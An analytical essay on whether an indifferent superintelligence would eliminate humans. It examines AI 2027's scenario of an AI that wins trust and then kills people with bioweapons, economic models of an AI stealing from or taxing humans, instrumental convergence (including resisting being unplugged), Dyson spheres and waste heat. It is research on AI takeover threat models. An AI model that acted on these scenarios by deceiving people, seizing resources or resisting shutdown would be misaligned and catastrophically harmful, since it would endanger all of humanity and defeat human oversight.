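*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race ahead. In the race ending, an AI with goals of its own gains people's trust and gets their help in building an enormous robot economy. It keeps people alive while that economy grows. In 2030, when it no longer needs them as workers and they have become an obstacle to the economy's expansion, it kills them with biological weapons. Its robots scan the victims' brains so that it can revive them later or study them without keeping them alive.

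This ending describes what could happen and isn't evidence that it will. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both comparisons are about the pace of AI progress, so they don't show whether the scenario is right about how soon robots could run an economy, or about whether an AI would kill anyone once they did.

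### Would an AI always need human repairers?

Some people think that the AI's dependence on upkeep might never end. The best-developed version of this view comes from Mark Neyer, who used to work on the reliability of Google's data centres. His *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022) responds to a mathematical model in which an AI has complete knowledge of the universe and its resources never decay. Neyer pointed out that real processors, cables and cooling pumps break all the time, and that an AI could be wrong about what it depends on. It would give up some usable resources if it protected too much, but it might destroy itself if it protected too little. He concluded that an AI might be extremely gentle with the people and machines around it because it could not be sure which of them it needed.

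He also thought that people would be hard to beat as repairers. They run on about 90 watts, heal themselves, reproduce and are made of common materials. The same person can unplug a fibre-optic cable or debug a neural network. At Google, Neyer had found that getting a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably was "really, really hard".

Neyer's *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* added that an AI might want to keep people as insurance, because nobody can predict a chaotic world far ahead and a different form of intelligence is vulnerable to different things. A severe solar storm, for example, could disable many electronics but leave people able to repair them. Neyer suggested watching for a fully automated data centre that could keep operating without the global supply chain, as a sign that AI's need for people was ending.

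In a comment on Neyer's first post, Donald Hobson accepted that an AI would depend on human-made chips at first, but thought it would quickly end that dependence. He said that even a million years is short on a cosmic timescale, and that no plan for reaching highly robust technology would take nearly that long. He suggested that an AI might pose as the remote chief executive of a small robotics company and have self-copying robots built somewhere isolated. Even if the robots took ten times as long as people to do everything, the AI could manage without people as long as the robots were reliable.

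Hobson also disputed that people take few resources to maintain. He estimated that photosynthesis is a tenth as efficient as solar power, so the land that feeds a 90-watt person could instead power a 900-watt robot. People also take years to train, need protection from radiation and sometimes rebel. The energy comparison is a good reply to Neyer's claim, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such a robot soon. A better robot also wouldn't make people useless immediately, because they might keep some jobs through comparative advantage, which depends on what else the robot could be doing.

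Hobson's timescale also gives an AI reason to be patient. Suppose it expects to pursue its goal for a billion years, and that any delay reduces what it could achieve proportionally. If it waited a century before removing people, almost everyone alive today would already have died, and the AI would lose one ten-millionth of what it could achieve. Ignoring any danger from people, it should wait whenever acting a century early would add more than one in ten million to its chance of breaking down for good. But the danger from people could easily outweigh the small benefit of waiting, so this calculation alone doesn't show that an AI would wait.

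An AGI might not have to wait until robots could do every job before it could do without people. A commenter on Neyer's second post argued that an AI could run on spare equipment while it finished its own supply chain. It could keep extra copies of its data and leave many drives switched off until it needed them. Silicon chips are the hardest parts to make, but they are less likely to fail than fans or capacitors. If 10% of its working computers failed each year and it could replace none of them, about 35% would still work after 10 years and about 1% after 44 years. An AI that could run its robots on 1% of its original computers would therefore have 44 years to start making new ones. But it would also need power throughout, and enough robots at the start to do the work.

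The AI could easily get this calculation wrong. Aaro Salosensaari, another commenter on Neyer's first post, pointed out that an AI might wreck the economy by acting on a flawed plan to run a chip factory more efficiently than the current economy does. An overconfident AI might also kill everyone and then break down itself, so people are safe during this period only if the AI both wants to survive and understands what its survival requires.

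The AI researcher Richard Ngo found Neyer's argument more convincing against suddenly killing people than against "gradually automating away all humans". Companies already automate work when machines become cheaper, so an AI might need to do little more than let them continue. Automation would also reduce people's power over the future, including any power to demand promises from the AI while it still needed people. Neyer welcomed the distinction and considered what gradual replacement would look like. In his second post, he suggested that an AI might spend a century augmenting people until they became part machine, which he thought would be a good outcome. A reader asked why the AI would improve people when it could replace them with robots that obeyed it.

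Even if an AI always needed people to repair it, they might be no better off than Yudkowsky and Soares's hens. A commenter on the forum post *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* suggested that an AI might breed people to be clever enough to repair it but not to fight it. Such an AI would have no use for people who would never be able to work, although killing the repairers' elderly parents would discourage the repairers from cooperating.

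## Trade between a superintelligence and people

People might still be worth keeping as producers even if machines could do every job better. An AI could hire them, or let them work and take a share of what they produced. These gains are part of *u*, the value of people's other uses, so premise 2 would be false while the gains lasted.

The usual reason to expect such trade to last is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than another producer would. Even a producer that is worse at making every good can have a comparative advantage in some of them.

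### Gains from trade

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person and an AI use energy to make hamburgers and cat videos.

| | Energy per hamburger | Energy per cat video | Hamburgers it could make instead of one video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules | 1 |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules | 4 |

The AI is 2,000 times as efficient as the person at making hamburgers and 500 times as efficient at making videos. But with the energy each needs to make one video, the AI could make four hamburgers and the person only one. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both save energy at any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video.

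The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. According to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a critical reply, Smith reasons that something such as chip production will always limit how many AIs can run, so the AIs will be busy with their most valuable work and leave other jobs for people.

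The reply is that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it would take to explain it to a person, and that a person might make something worse out of the same materials. One reader of *why comparative advantage does not help horses* compared this to a toddler who offers to make dinner from $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler gives up little by cooking, but the dinner may well be worth less than the ingredients. These problems could rule out many jobs, but they matter less when people work with their own materials and the AI buys only the finished product.

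### Low wages and theft

Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. In the example, a person uses 10,000 joules to make a video that the AI could make with 20, so the AI would never pay more than 20 joules' worth of goods for it. People with their own energy supply still gain from the trade, but anyone who had to buy energy at the price it is worth to the AI would lose at least 9,980 joules' worth of goods on every video.

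Smith accepts that something like this could happen. If AI became valuable enough, its owners might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. He expects governments to prevent this, but they could do so only while they still had power over the AIs.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that can employ both people and AIs, also distinguishes having a job from earning a good wage. In one example, all fourteen people keep their jobs when a basic AGI arrives, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' wages from 2.41 to 1.30. People can remain cost-effective alongside a superintelligence if their wages are low enough, given their relative productivity and the cost of computing. But those wages must also be at least as good as what people could get without the job, and there may be no wage that meets both conditions.

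The theory also assumes that each side can refuse to trade and keep what it has. If the AI could take the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos with them. By trading, it uses 10 joules and gets one video. Ricardo's theory shows that both sides can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but it doesn't compare trade with theft.

The essay about horses makes this point with Ricardo's example of England and Portugal trading cloth and wine. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still have reason to give each country the work in which it had a comparative advantage, but he would decide whether the Portuguese gained anything. He might take their labor, their land or both.

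Economic forecasts about AI often assume that AIs will respect property. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that human and AI economies on the same planet might conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that a capable enough AI might seize all physical capital. The paper's analysis of taxes and benefits then assumes this does not happen.

A large difference in power doesn't always rule out trade. People sometimes say that AI won't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replied that ants could do plenty of useful work for us, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, and that we don't trade with them because we can't communicate with them. An AI could communicate with people. But ants would be useful mainly because we can't yet build cheap robots of their size, and a superintelligence might be able to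 build machines for any work people could do.

### Thompson's four cases

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) examines what an AI would do if it could steal. He assumes that the AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own. In his example, it needs people's zinc to make paperclips. He considers four cases, each worse for people than the one before.

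**Sanctions.** People are still strong enough to punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity or computing power. The AI would most like to steal the zinc unpunished, but it would rather buy the zinc than be punished for stealing it, so it buys if it expects punishment. This works only if punishing the AI would hurt people less than putting up with the theft, since otherwise their threat is not credible.

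In the case of rival AIs, each AI is too strong for people to punish but controls only its own area, and people can move some of their production elsewhere. An AI that took everything would drive people away, so if it is patient enough, it "skims" instead, leaving them just enough to make them stay.

In the monopoly case, one AI dominates and people have nowhere to go. If the AI takes everything, people have little reason to produce more zinc, so it may do better to tax them. Thompson compares such an AI to an autocrat who looks after the tax base.

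**Trade on credit.** The AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. People therefore produce only what they need for themselves. Since the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made, it may pay for some in advance. Suppose buying zinc is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 30. Delivery takes a short time, so the AI will buy if it values a gain at delivery at least 60% as much as the same gain now.

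The monopolist is the most important case here, because people can neither punish it nor escape from it. Thompson's condition for taxing uses four quantities:

- *S* is what the AI gets in the first period if it takes everything.
- *T* is what it gets in each period if it taxes people.
- *s* is what it gets in each later period after taking everything, when people produce less.
- *δ* is its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 giving how much it values a gain one period later compared with now.

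Taxing forever is worth *T* / (1 − *δ*) to the AI. Taking everything is worth *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*). The AI therefore taxes people if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right-hand side is how much more the AI would get now by stealing than by taxing, and the left-hand side is the discounted drop in what it would get from stealing afterwards. If *S* = 100, *T* = 60 and *s* = 10, the AI taxes if *δ* is at least 40/90, or about 0.44. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 600 and stealing 190.

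Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns that developers who try to make AIs safer by giving them short-term goals might make a powerful AI more likely to steal. Even a patient AI might be a terrible ruler. Thompson accepts that it could enslave people. It would then give them food, healthcare and education to the extent that this increased what it could extract from them.

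### If machines can replace people

In Thompson's model, the AI loses income after stealing everything because only people can produce zinc. He explains in a footnote that the AI might be better at making zinc but would leave this work to people because its processing power could be worth more in interstellar engineering. The tax base itself therefore depends on comparative advantage.

We can extend the model, in a way that Thompson does not, by letting the AI put machines on the land it takes. Let *M* be what the machines yield in each later period, after their upkeep. *M* then replaces *s*, and the AI taxes people only if

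*δ*(*S* − *M*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose *M* is 80 and the other numbers stay the same. The left-hand side is then less than 20 and the right-hand side is 40, so taking beats taxing at every discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, taking is worth 820 and taxing 600.

The same is true whenever *M* is at least as large as *T*, because taking then gives the AI more in the first period and no less in any later period. If the machines were somewhat worse, with *M* at 50, the AI would tax people at any discount factor of 0.8 or more.

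Patience protects people from a thief in Thompson's model, but it can make replacement more attractive. Suppose the machines cost *K* to build, and the AI pays this in the first period. Taking is then better if

*K* < (*S* − *T*) + *δ*(*M* − *T*) / (1 − *δ*)

With the same numbers, an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would replace people if the machines cost less than 60. At 0.99, it would replace them if the machines cost less than 2,020, because it cares much more about the extra 20 it would get in every later period.

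The argument for elimination therefore does not need premise 2 to be strictly true. People could produce more than they consumed and pay the AI a large tax every year, and the AI would still gain by replacing them if machines could produce enough more with the same resources to cover the cost of the change. What people produce counts toward *u*, while what machines could produce with those resources counts toward *g*, the AI's gain from people's absence.

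The comparison matters only if land, or something else that people use, is scarce. An AI with more land than it could use would do better to put its machines on the empty land and tax people as well. Even if land were scarce, the AI might confine people instead of killing them.

At the end of his paper, Thompson considers an AI that does not need anything people produce. He assumes that it doesn't want the resources they hold either, so it would have little reason to steal. It might still harm people by accident, for instance through pollution, and he suggests that they could pay it to stop. He does not consider an AI that has no use for people but wants their land.

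Thompson concludes that an AI would steal without restraint only if people could neither punish it nor leave, and it was impatient. If machines are good enough, unrestrained theft no longer requires impatience. Leaving might not help much, because rival AIs with the same machines would have no reason to compete for human workers. And an AI that could make its own zinc would not pay people for it in advance. Of the protections in Thompson's model, only the threat of punishment does not depend on people being useful.

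Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a similar result with a model of bargaining. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people, and let *x* be the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about people would give up at most a share 1 − *θ* in return for their help. Assuming that *x* is also enough to keep people working, trade can leave them as well off as before only if

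*x* < 1 − *θ*

If people need a tenth of all resources, for example, trade is no longer enough to secure that share once the AI can produce 90% of its output alone. If it can produce everything alone, any resources it leaves to people are a pure loss to it, unless they can still harm its interests. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that AIs will become more independent as they become more capable. The standard is also much higher than survival, since people could be far worse off than before AI and still live.

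AIs that competed for human partners might offer people better terms, but never more than 1 − *θ*. But Mohseni shows that if several identical groups of people could each supply what an AI needed, they would undercut one another until each got only what it would have had without a deal. To profit from the AI's dependence, people would have to bargain together or control something it could not get elsewhere.

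### Horses, cows and better trading partners

Nate Soares also made the replacement argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He wrote that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could "rearrange your atoms into an even better trading partner". People are unlikely to be the best trading partners anyone could make from the same matter. In a footnote, he added that the AI could make a drone that would work without payment.

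Soares's argument is weak if we take the part about atoms literally. All living people together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, and the world makes more than four times that much steel every year. An AI short of materials would gain little from human bodies. It might gain much more from the land and energy that people use. If we replace atoms with land and energy, the argument closely resembles the extension of Thompson's model.

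Soares compared horses with cows. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car. People still keep many cows because they don't yet know how to turn the same matter into something more useful, though laboratory-grown meat might change that. In terms of the extended model, *M* has overtaken *T* for most working horses but not yet for cows.

According to a commenter on the essay about horses, the number of horses in the United States peaked at about 20 million in 1912, fell to 4.5 million in 1959 and has since recovered to about 6.65 million. Soares attributes the survival of the remaining horses to people who enjoy having them around, but premise 1 rules out the AI keeping people for that reason.

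The decline in the horse population took nearly fifty years, and horses live for only about 25 to 30. Owners could therefore have caused it just by breeding fewer foals, though they did send many horses to slaughter. A patient AI might likewise let the human population shrink as it built machines to replace people. That could end humanity without counting as elimination, since nobody would have to be killed.

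Mohseni points out a similar case in biology. Most complex cells depend on mitochondria, the structures that supply much of their energy. But the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do an essential job the mitochondrion had done.

Unlike horses and mitochondria, people can learn new kinds of work. An AI might always depend on people if new tasks that only they could do kept appearing. But a superintelligence would probably learn most new tasks faster than people could, whereas cars and tractors replaced horses only at particular tasks.

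### How long could trade last?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) give perhaps the most careful defence of lasting trade. They propose that the law let AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. They think people and AIs would then have more to gain from peace than from war.

They illustrate this with a repeated game. If one side attacks while the other is peaceful, the attacker gets 5,000, the victim gets nothing and the game ends. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If they trade, each gets 3 and they play again. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has more than it could have won by attacking in the first round.

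Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and remark that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But with a discount factor of *δ* per round, even endless trade is worth only 3 / (1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth 3,000, so more rounds are not always enough. The 0.9994 threshold may not be very demanding if the rounds are short, since 0.9994 a day is about 0.80 a year. The numbers are only illustrative.

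A more serious problem is that the model treats the attacker's gain as a fixed sum. If an AI could also earn 3 or more per round by using what it had seized, trade would never yield as much as attack, however patient the AI was. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. In one experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace, but neither Israelis nor Palestinians could replace the other side with machines, as a superintelligence might.

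Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if people had nothing left to offer. They reply that people might still have something to offer even if AIs became better at everything, depending on which resource the AIs were short of. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It can copy itself, so it is not short of time, but every copy needs chips and electricity.

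If the AI is short of chips, it has a reason to hire people to maintain its servers. A robot would take up processing power that the AI could use to find primes, whereas people don't need chips. In return, it could give them energy or useful inventions, which it could more easily spare. But if it is short of energy, people use up what it needs. Salib and Goldstein concede that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

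The argument is appealing because it works however intelligent the AI is. There are infinitely many primes, so the AI would always have a better use for its chips than replacing people. In the extended model, a shortage of chips would keep *M* low, because the machines that replaced people would need chips too.

But an AI that was short of chips would try to make more of them. Chip factories take years to build, so the shortage could last for some time. Once the AI had enough factories, it would be short of whatever else it needed to make and run chips, probably energy and perhaps land. It could also run its repair robots on older chips that were of little use for finding primes. People would then stop being useful for repair work even while the best chips were still scarce.

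The AI might also need far fewer than eight billion people. Salib and Goldstein expect trade between people and AIs to involve many kinds of work, and think it might become more complex than today's global economy. In that case, the AI might have jobs for most adults. But if it wanted little more than server maintenance, a few million workers might be enough, and everyone else would use land and energy without producing anything it wanted.

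## Using the resources people depend on

People who produced nothing an AI wanted would still use land, fuel and the sunlight that grows their food. An AI indifferent to them could probably find its own uses for these resources, which is the main reason to think that *g*, the AI's gain from people's absence, is above zero. This argument rests on the thesis of instrumental convergence.

### Why different goals need the same resources

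In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), an influential early version of the thesis, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have drives to protect themselves and acquire resources, among others. By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games after someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to resist. It plays better with more computing power, so it has a reason to break into other machines. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and usable energy, and nothing in the robot's goal makes it care whom it hurts to get them. He added in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that such a system would want resources quickly,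 because it could then use them for longer and stop others from taking them. It might trade for people's resources, but it might also steal them or kill their owners.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and stated it more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some means make success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have good reasons to file their tax returns but seldom feel a drive to, and an AI could likewise collect resources without anything like greed.

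Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* illustrates the idea with an explorer who finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. She can guess that someone built it for a purpose, even though she can't tell whether they wanted to make cars or computers, because both kinds of factory need to move materials and power efficiently.

Even an AI with a modest goal could keep finding uses for more resources. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there were 32 and that each met the specification, and then check again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the AI would continue unless it had something better to do or checking had a downside. Similarly, an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the universe to build defences for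 that planet.

One exception, mentioned in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, is an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Bostrom also accepted that an AI might not find more resources worth acquiring if it had no easy way to gather and use them, and that powerful rivals would complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the thesis itself in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

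Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already applied the idea to people in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that an AI neither hates nor loves people, but their bodies consist of "atoms which it can use for something else". Human bodies are a poor source of materials, so the remark makes more sense if it also covers the farmland, water, air and sunlight that people need. Bostrom made the same point in a footnote, writing that people might be threats to an AI, but "they certainly constitute physical resources".

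### A mathematical version

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into a simple model. They divide the universe into *n* regions, one of which might be the region where people live. Each region is in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action in each region and divides its resources among them. It can take some actions only if it has the right resources, and some actions produce new ones. Resources here include technology as well as matter and energy. When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores:

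*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ

It follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. The argument then needs four definitions.

- The agent is **indifferent** to a region if it gives the region the same score whatever state the region ends up in.
- A **null action** brings in no new resources from the region where the agent takes it.
- A **cheap lunch** is a series of actions in one region that returns everything it uses and brings in something new at least once.
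- A cheap lunch is **compatible** with a plan if it uses only resources that the plan leaves spare.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch" because panels eventually return the energy used to make them. But their formal definition requires every step to return what it used, so panels qualify only if a step is long enough for them to return that energy.

If the agent has a plan that takes nothing from the human region, and there is a compatible cheap lunch there, the agent can add the cheap lunch to its plan and do exactly as well as before (Lemma 1). This is because everything outside the human region stays the same, and the agent doesn't care what happens inside it. So if the original plan was one of the best available, at least one of the best plans takes something from the human region (Theorem 1).

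This result is weak because it shows only that the agent has no reason to stay out of the human region, and another equally good plan may leave the region alone. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the agent has a reason to take from it. If a compatible cheap lunch in the human region would supply what the agent needs to score higher in the other regions than it could without taking anything from the human one, then every one of its best plans takes something from the human region.

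Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares a little about the human region. Δ is the biggest difference the region's state could make to the agent's total score. The agent will still take the region's resources if they let it score more than *u* + Δ elsewhere. For example, if it could score 100 without the resources and 103 with them, it would take them as long as Δ was less than 3. In the notation for the argument as a whole, the 3 corresponds to *g* − *c*, the net gain from removing people, and Δ is the most that any intrinsic value the agent places on them could count against removing them.

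Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent won't leave people alone unless it intrinsically values the state of the region where they live. Their theorems also allow that the agent may leave the region alone if getting its resources would use up more than they are worth, as they acknowledge later in the paper. An indifferent AI therefore has a reason to interfere only if it would gain more than it uses up, which is premise 4.

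### The toy universe

They also describe a tiny universe in which an agent always gains by interfering. Each region contains the same number of bits, *m*, and every bit starts as a 0 or a 1. The agent can burn a bit, which scrambles it permanently and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but it may give more weight to some regions than to others.

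Suppose there are two regions of four bits. People live in the first, 0101, and the agent gives it no weight. The second is 0000. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, its best plan is to burn two bits in the second region and turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns all four of the people's bits instead, it can turn the whole second region into 1s and score 4. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the other regions start with at least *m* zeros between them, every best plan burns all, or all but one, of the bits in the region the agent is indifferent to.

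An agent that gives the region some weight may still kill the people in it. If the agent valued each 1 in their region twice as much as a 1 elsewhere, it would change 0101 into 1111. If the people needed the pattern 0101 to stay alive, this would kill them, just as burning it would. This agent values something about the place where people live without valuing the people, much like Yudkowsky and Soares's AI that values symmetry. So intrinsic value protects people only if the agent values something close to what they need.

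### What the model leaves out

Burning a bit in the toy universe takes no effort and carries no danger, so *c* is zero and any useful gain is enough reason to do it. In the general model, actions can use up resources, but the agent's situation is still much simpler than a real AI's would be.

The model doesn't penalize delay, because the agent scores only the final state. The agent can also act in every region at every step, so it never has to decide whether to mine the asteroids or the Earth first. A real AI with limited machinery might start wherever energy was easiest to collect and reach some places late or not at all. But an AI in a hurry would have another reason to disregard people, because working around them would slow it down.

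The agent has no rivals either. Each region changes only in response to what the agent does there, so people in one region can't attack the agent's machines in another. A competing AI might be able to punish the agent for taking too much, but competition could also make people less safe. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that AIs at war with each other might have to grow fast or seize people's resources to win. A delay of a few days could then make an AI lose much of what it might have had, even if the same delay would hardly matter without rivals.

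The agent also knows exactly what each of its actions will do, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit makes it more or less omniscient. An AI that was less sure of the results might keep people in case they proved useful later, or avoid a fight it could lose. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that uncertainty about winning makes an attack less likely to succeed and gives the AI less motive to attack when it could cooperate.

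Taking resources from a region need not kill anyone. Theorem 2 guarantees only one action that brings in a new resource, and buying a tonne of copper or putting solar panels in an empty desert would count. The result in the toy universe is much grimmer because every bit can serve as fuel, the agent can always use more fuel, and nothing in the people's region is worth more to it intact. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent would trade with people for as long as trade brought in more than force. The theorems make it hard to believe that a powerful, indifferent AI would ignore the Earth altogether, but they don't show how much of it the AI would take.

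### The biosphere and the Sun

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares objected that even if the asteroid belt were a better place for solar panels, an AI could put panels there and still take what it wanted from the Earth. An argument that the AI would leave the Earth alone has to show that it would lose more by taking the Earth's resources than it would gain.

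Soares argued the same way in *But why would the AI kill us?*. An AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so an indifferent AI should harvest both as long as the biosphere contains more energy than the AI would spend collecting it. He recalled, without checking the calculation, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day.

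Soares's figure of ten days was roughly right. According to Resilience's *The Earth's Battery Is Running Low*, living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon and store 1.92 × 10²² joules of chemical energy. This is about 35 million joules per kilogram of carbon, which is reasonable for dry wood. Spread over the Earth's land, it comes to about 130 million joules per square metre, or four to five days of average sunlight as measured above the atmosphere. Clouds and air reduce the sunlight that reaches the ground, so the same energy equals more days of sunlight there, closer to Soares's ten.

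Whether this is a lot of energy depends on how much the AI already has.

| Rate of energy use | How long the biosphere's energy would last |
|---|---|
| Feeding everyone alive | about 1,000 years |
| All human energy use today | about 30 years |
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | about 1.3 days |
| The Sun's entire output | about 1/20,000 of a second |

The first figure comes from the University of Georgia's *Earth's battery running low*, an article about the research behind the Resilience figures. That figure is based on the assumption that people could eat the whole biosphere. The other figures are the biosphere's energy divided by each rate.

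An AI that had just taken over and was running on today's power supply might find thirty years' worth of fuel very useful, but it would have to cut down, move and burn the world's forests to get it. Solar panels with 20% efficiency, spread over the same land, would collect as much energy in about six weeks and then keep working. So an AI that could build panels on that scale would gain much more from the land than from the plants. Once it could use the Sun's whole output, it would collect as much energy as the biosphere holds in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Soares suggested that an early boost could speed up the AI's expansion and let it reach galaxies that would otherwise drift out of range, but this matters only if the AI wants distant galaxies and can use the fuel while it is still short of energy.

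The energy in people's bodies matters even less. All animals, including humans, contain only about 2 of the biosphere's 550 billion tonnes of carbon, according to *The Woody Planet*. If an AI burned the rest of the biosphere and left the animals, it would give up less than 0.4% of the energy, but the animals, including people, would still starve.

An AI's use of the Sun would be a much more serious threat. Soares imagines that an AI might capture the Sun's light by surrounding it with a Dyson sphere, a vast shell or swarm of solar collectors. Unless the AI let some light through, crops would stop growing immediately, the Earth would freeze, and people would die without being attacked directly. The AI would have a very strong reason to build the sphere, because the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives.

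### Killing people without a reason to kill them

Killing people would not help the AI build the Dyson sphere, so it would have no reason to aim to kill them. But it would still have a reason to build the sphere, which would kill them as a side effect, and it would have no reason to change its plans to spare them.

This changes how we should read premise 4. So far, *g* and *c* have described an AI that removes people deliberately. If people die as a side effect, the comparison is between two ways of pursuing the same project, one that takes care to keep people alive and one that doesn't. We can let *g* be the difference in value between them, which is what the AI saves by being careless. Since it makes no extra effort to kill anyone, *c* shrinks to whatever people can do to stop the project or punish the AI for it. An AI that was too powerful to stop would be careless if

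*g* > *v* + *r* + *u*

where the right-hand side is still people's intrinsic value, research value and other uses to the AI.

This makes the argument stronger in one respect, because people could die without the AI having any reason to attack them, as long as it had no reason to protect them. An AI that has no use for people might never bother to carry out a massacre, but it would also never bother to leave a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth. The argument is weaker in another respect, because the AI wouldn't resist protecting people if someone made it possible without any sacrifice on the AI's part.

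### Waste heat

Long before an AI enclosed the Sun, ordinary industrial growth could make the Earth too hot for people. Christiano thought the by-products of rapid industrialisation were a more plausible and much more important danger than the Dyson sphere. An AI might clean up some of these by-products, such as carbon dioxide. But almost all the energy that machines use on Earth ends up as heat, and no technology can prevent this entirely.

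Waste heat has little effect on the climate today. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts humanity's energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Spread over the planet, this is 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air.

The Earth absorbs much more energy than this from the Sun. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre, but because the Earth is a rotating sphere, the average over its surface is a quarter of this. It reflects about 30%. With a surface area of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, it therefore absorbs

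1,360 × ¼ × 0.7 × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts

This is about 5,900 times humanity's energy use, or between 12 and 13 doublings, since 2¹² is 4,096 and 2¹³ is 8,192.

People would be in trouble well before the last of these doublings. A warmer planet radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so it warms until it gives off as much as it receives. If *f* is waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight, and the Earth's average temperature is now 288 kelvin (about 15°C), Balbi and Lingam's model gives a warming of

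Δ*T* = 288 × [(1 + *f*)^¼ − 1]

Applying this to successive doublings gives the following results.

| Doublings from today | Waste heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 7 | 2% | 1.5°C |
| 9 | 9% | 6°C |
| 10 | 17% | 12°C |
| 12 | 69% | 41°C |
| 13 | 139% | 70°C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of 6°C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12°C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people. At about 42°C of warming, the planet could start to lose its oceans to space. Some people might survive 12°C of warming near the poles or in cooled buildings if they still had food and power, but hardly anyone could survive 42°C without the AI's help. Their model is very simple, and Balbi and Lingam expect it to underestimate the warming because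 it ignores other ways growth would change the climate.

The speed of growth is harder to predict than its effects. If energy use grew 2% a year, roughly the average since the start of the industrial era, nine doublings would take about 315 years. If robots built more robots and the AI's energy use doubled every year, the same growth would take nine years, and warming would rise from 6°C to about 40°C in the next three.

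An AI could avoid some of the heat by using solar power, since much of the sunlight that panels absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add only about 30% as much heat as nuclear or fossil fuels for the same energy. Real panels would add more heat, and they would also take up land. Even if no air or clouds dimmed the sunlight, panels with 20% efficiency would have to cover slightly more than all the land on Earth after nine doublings, leaving people nowhere to grow food.

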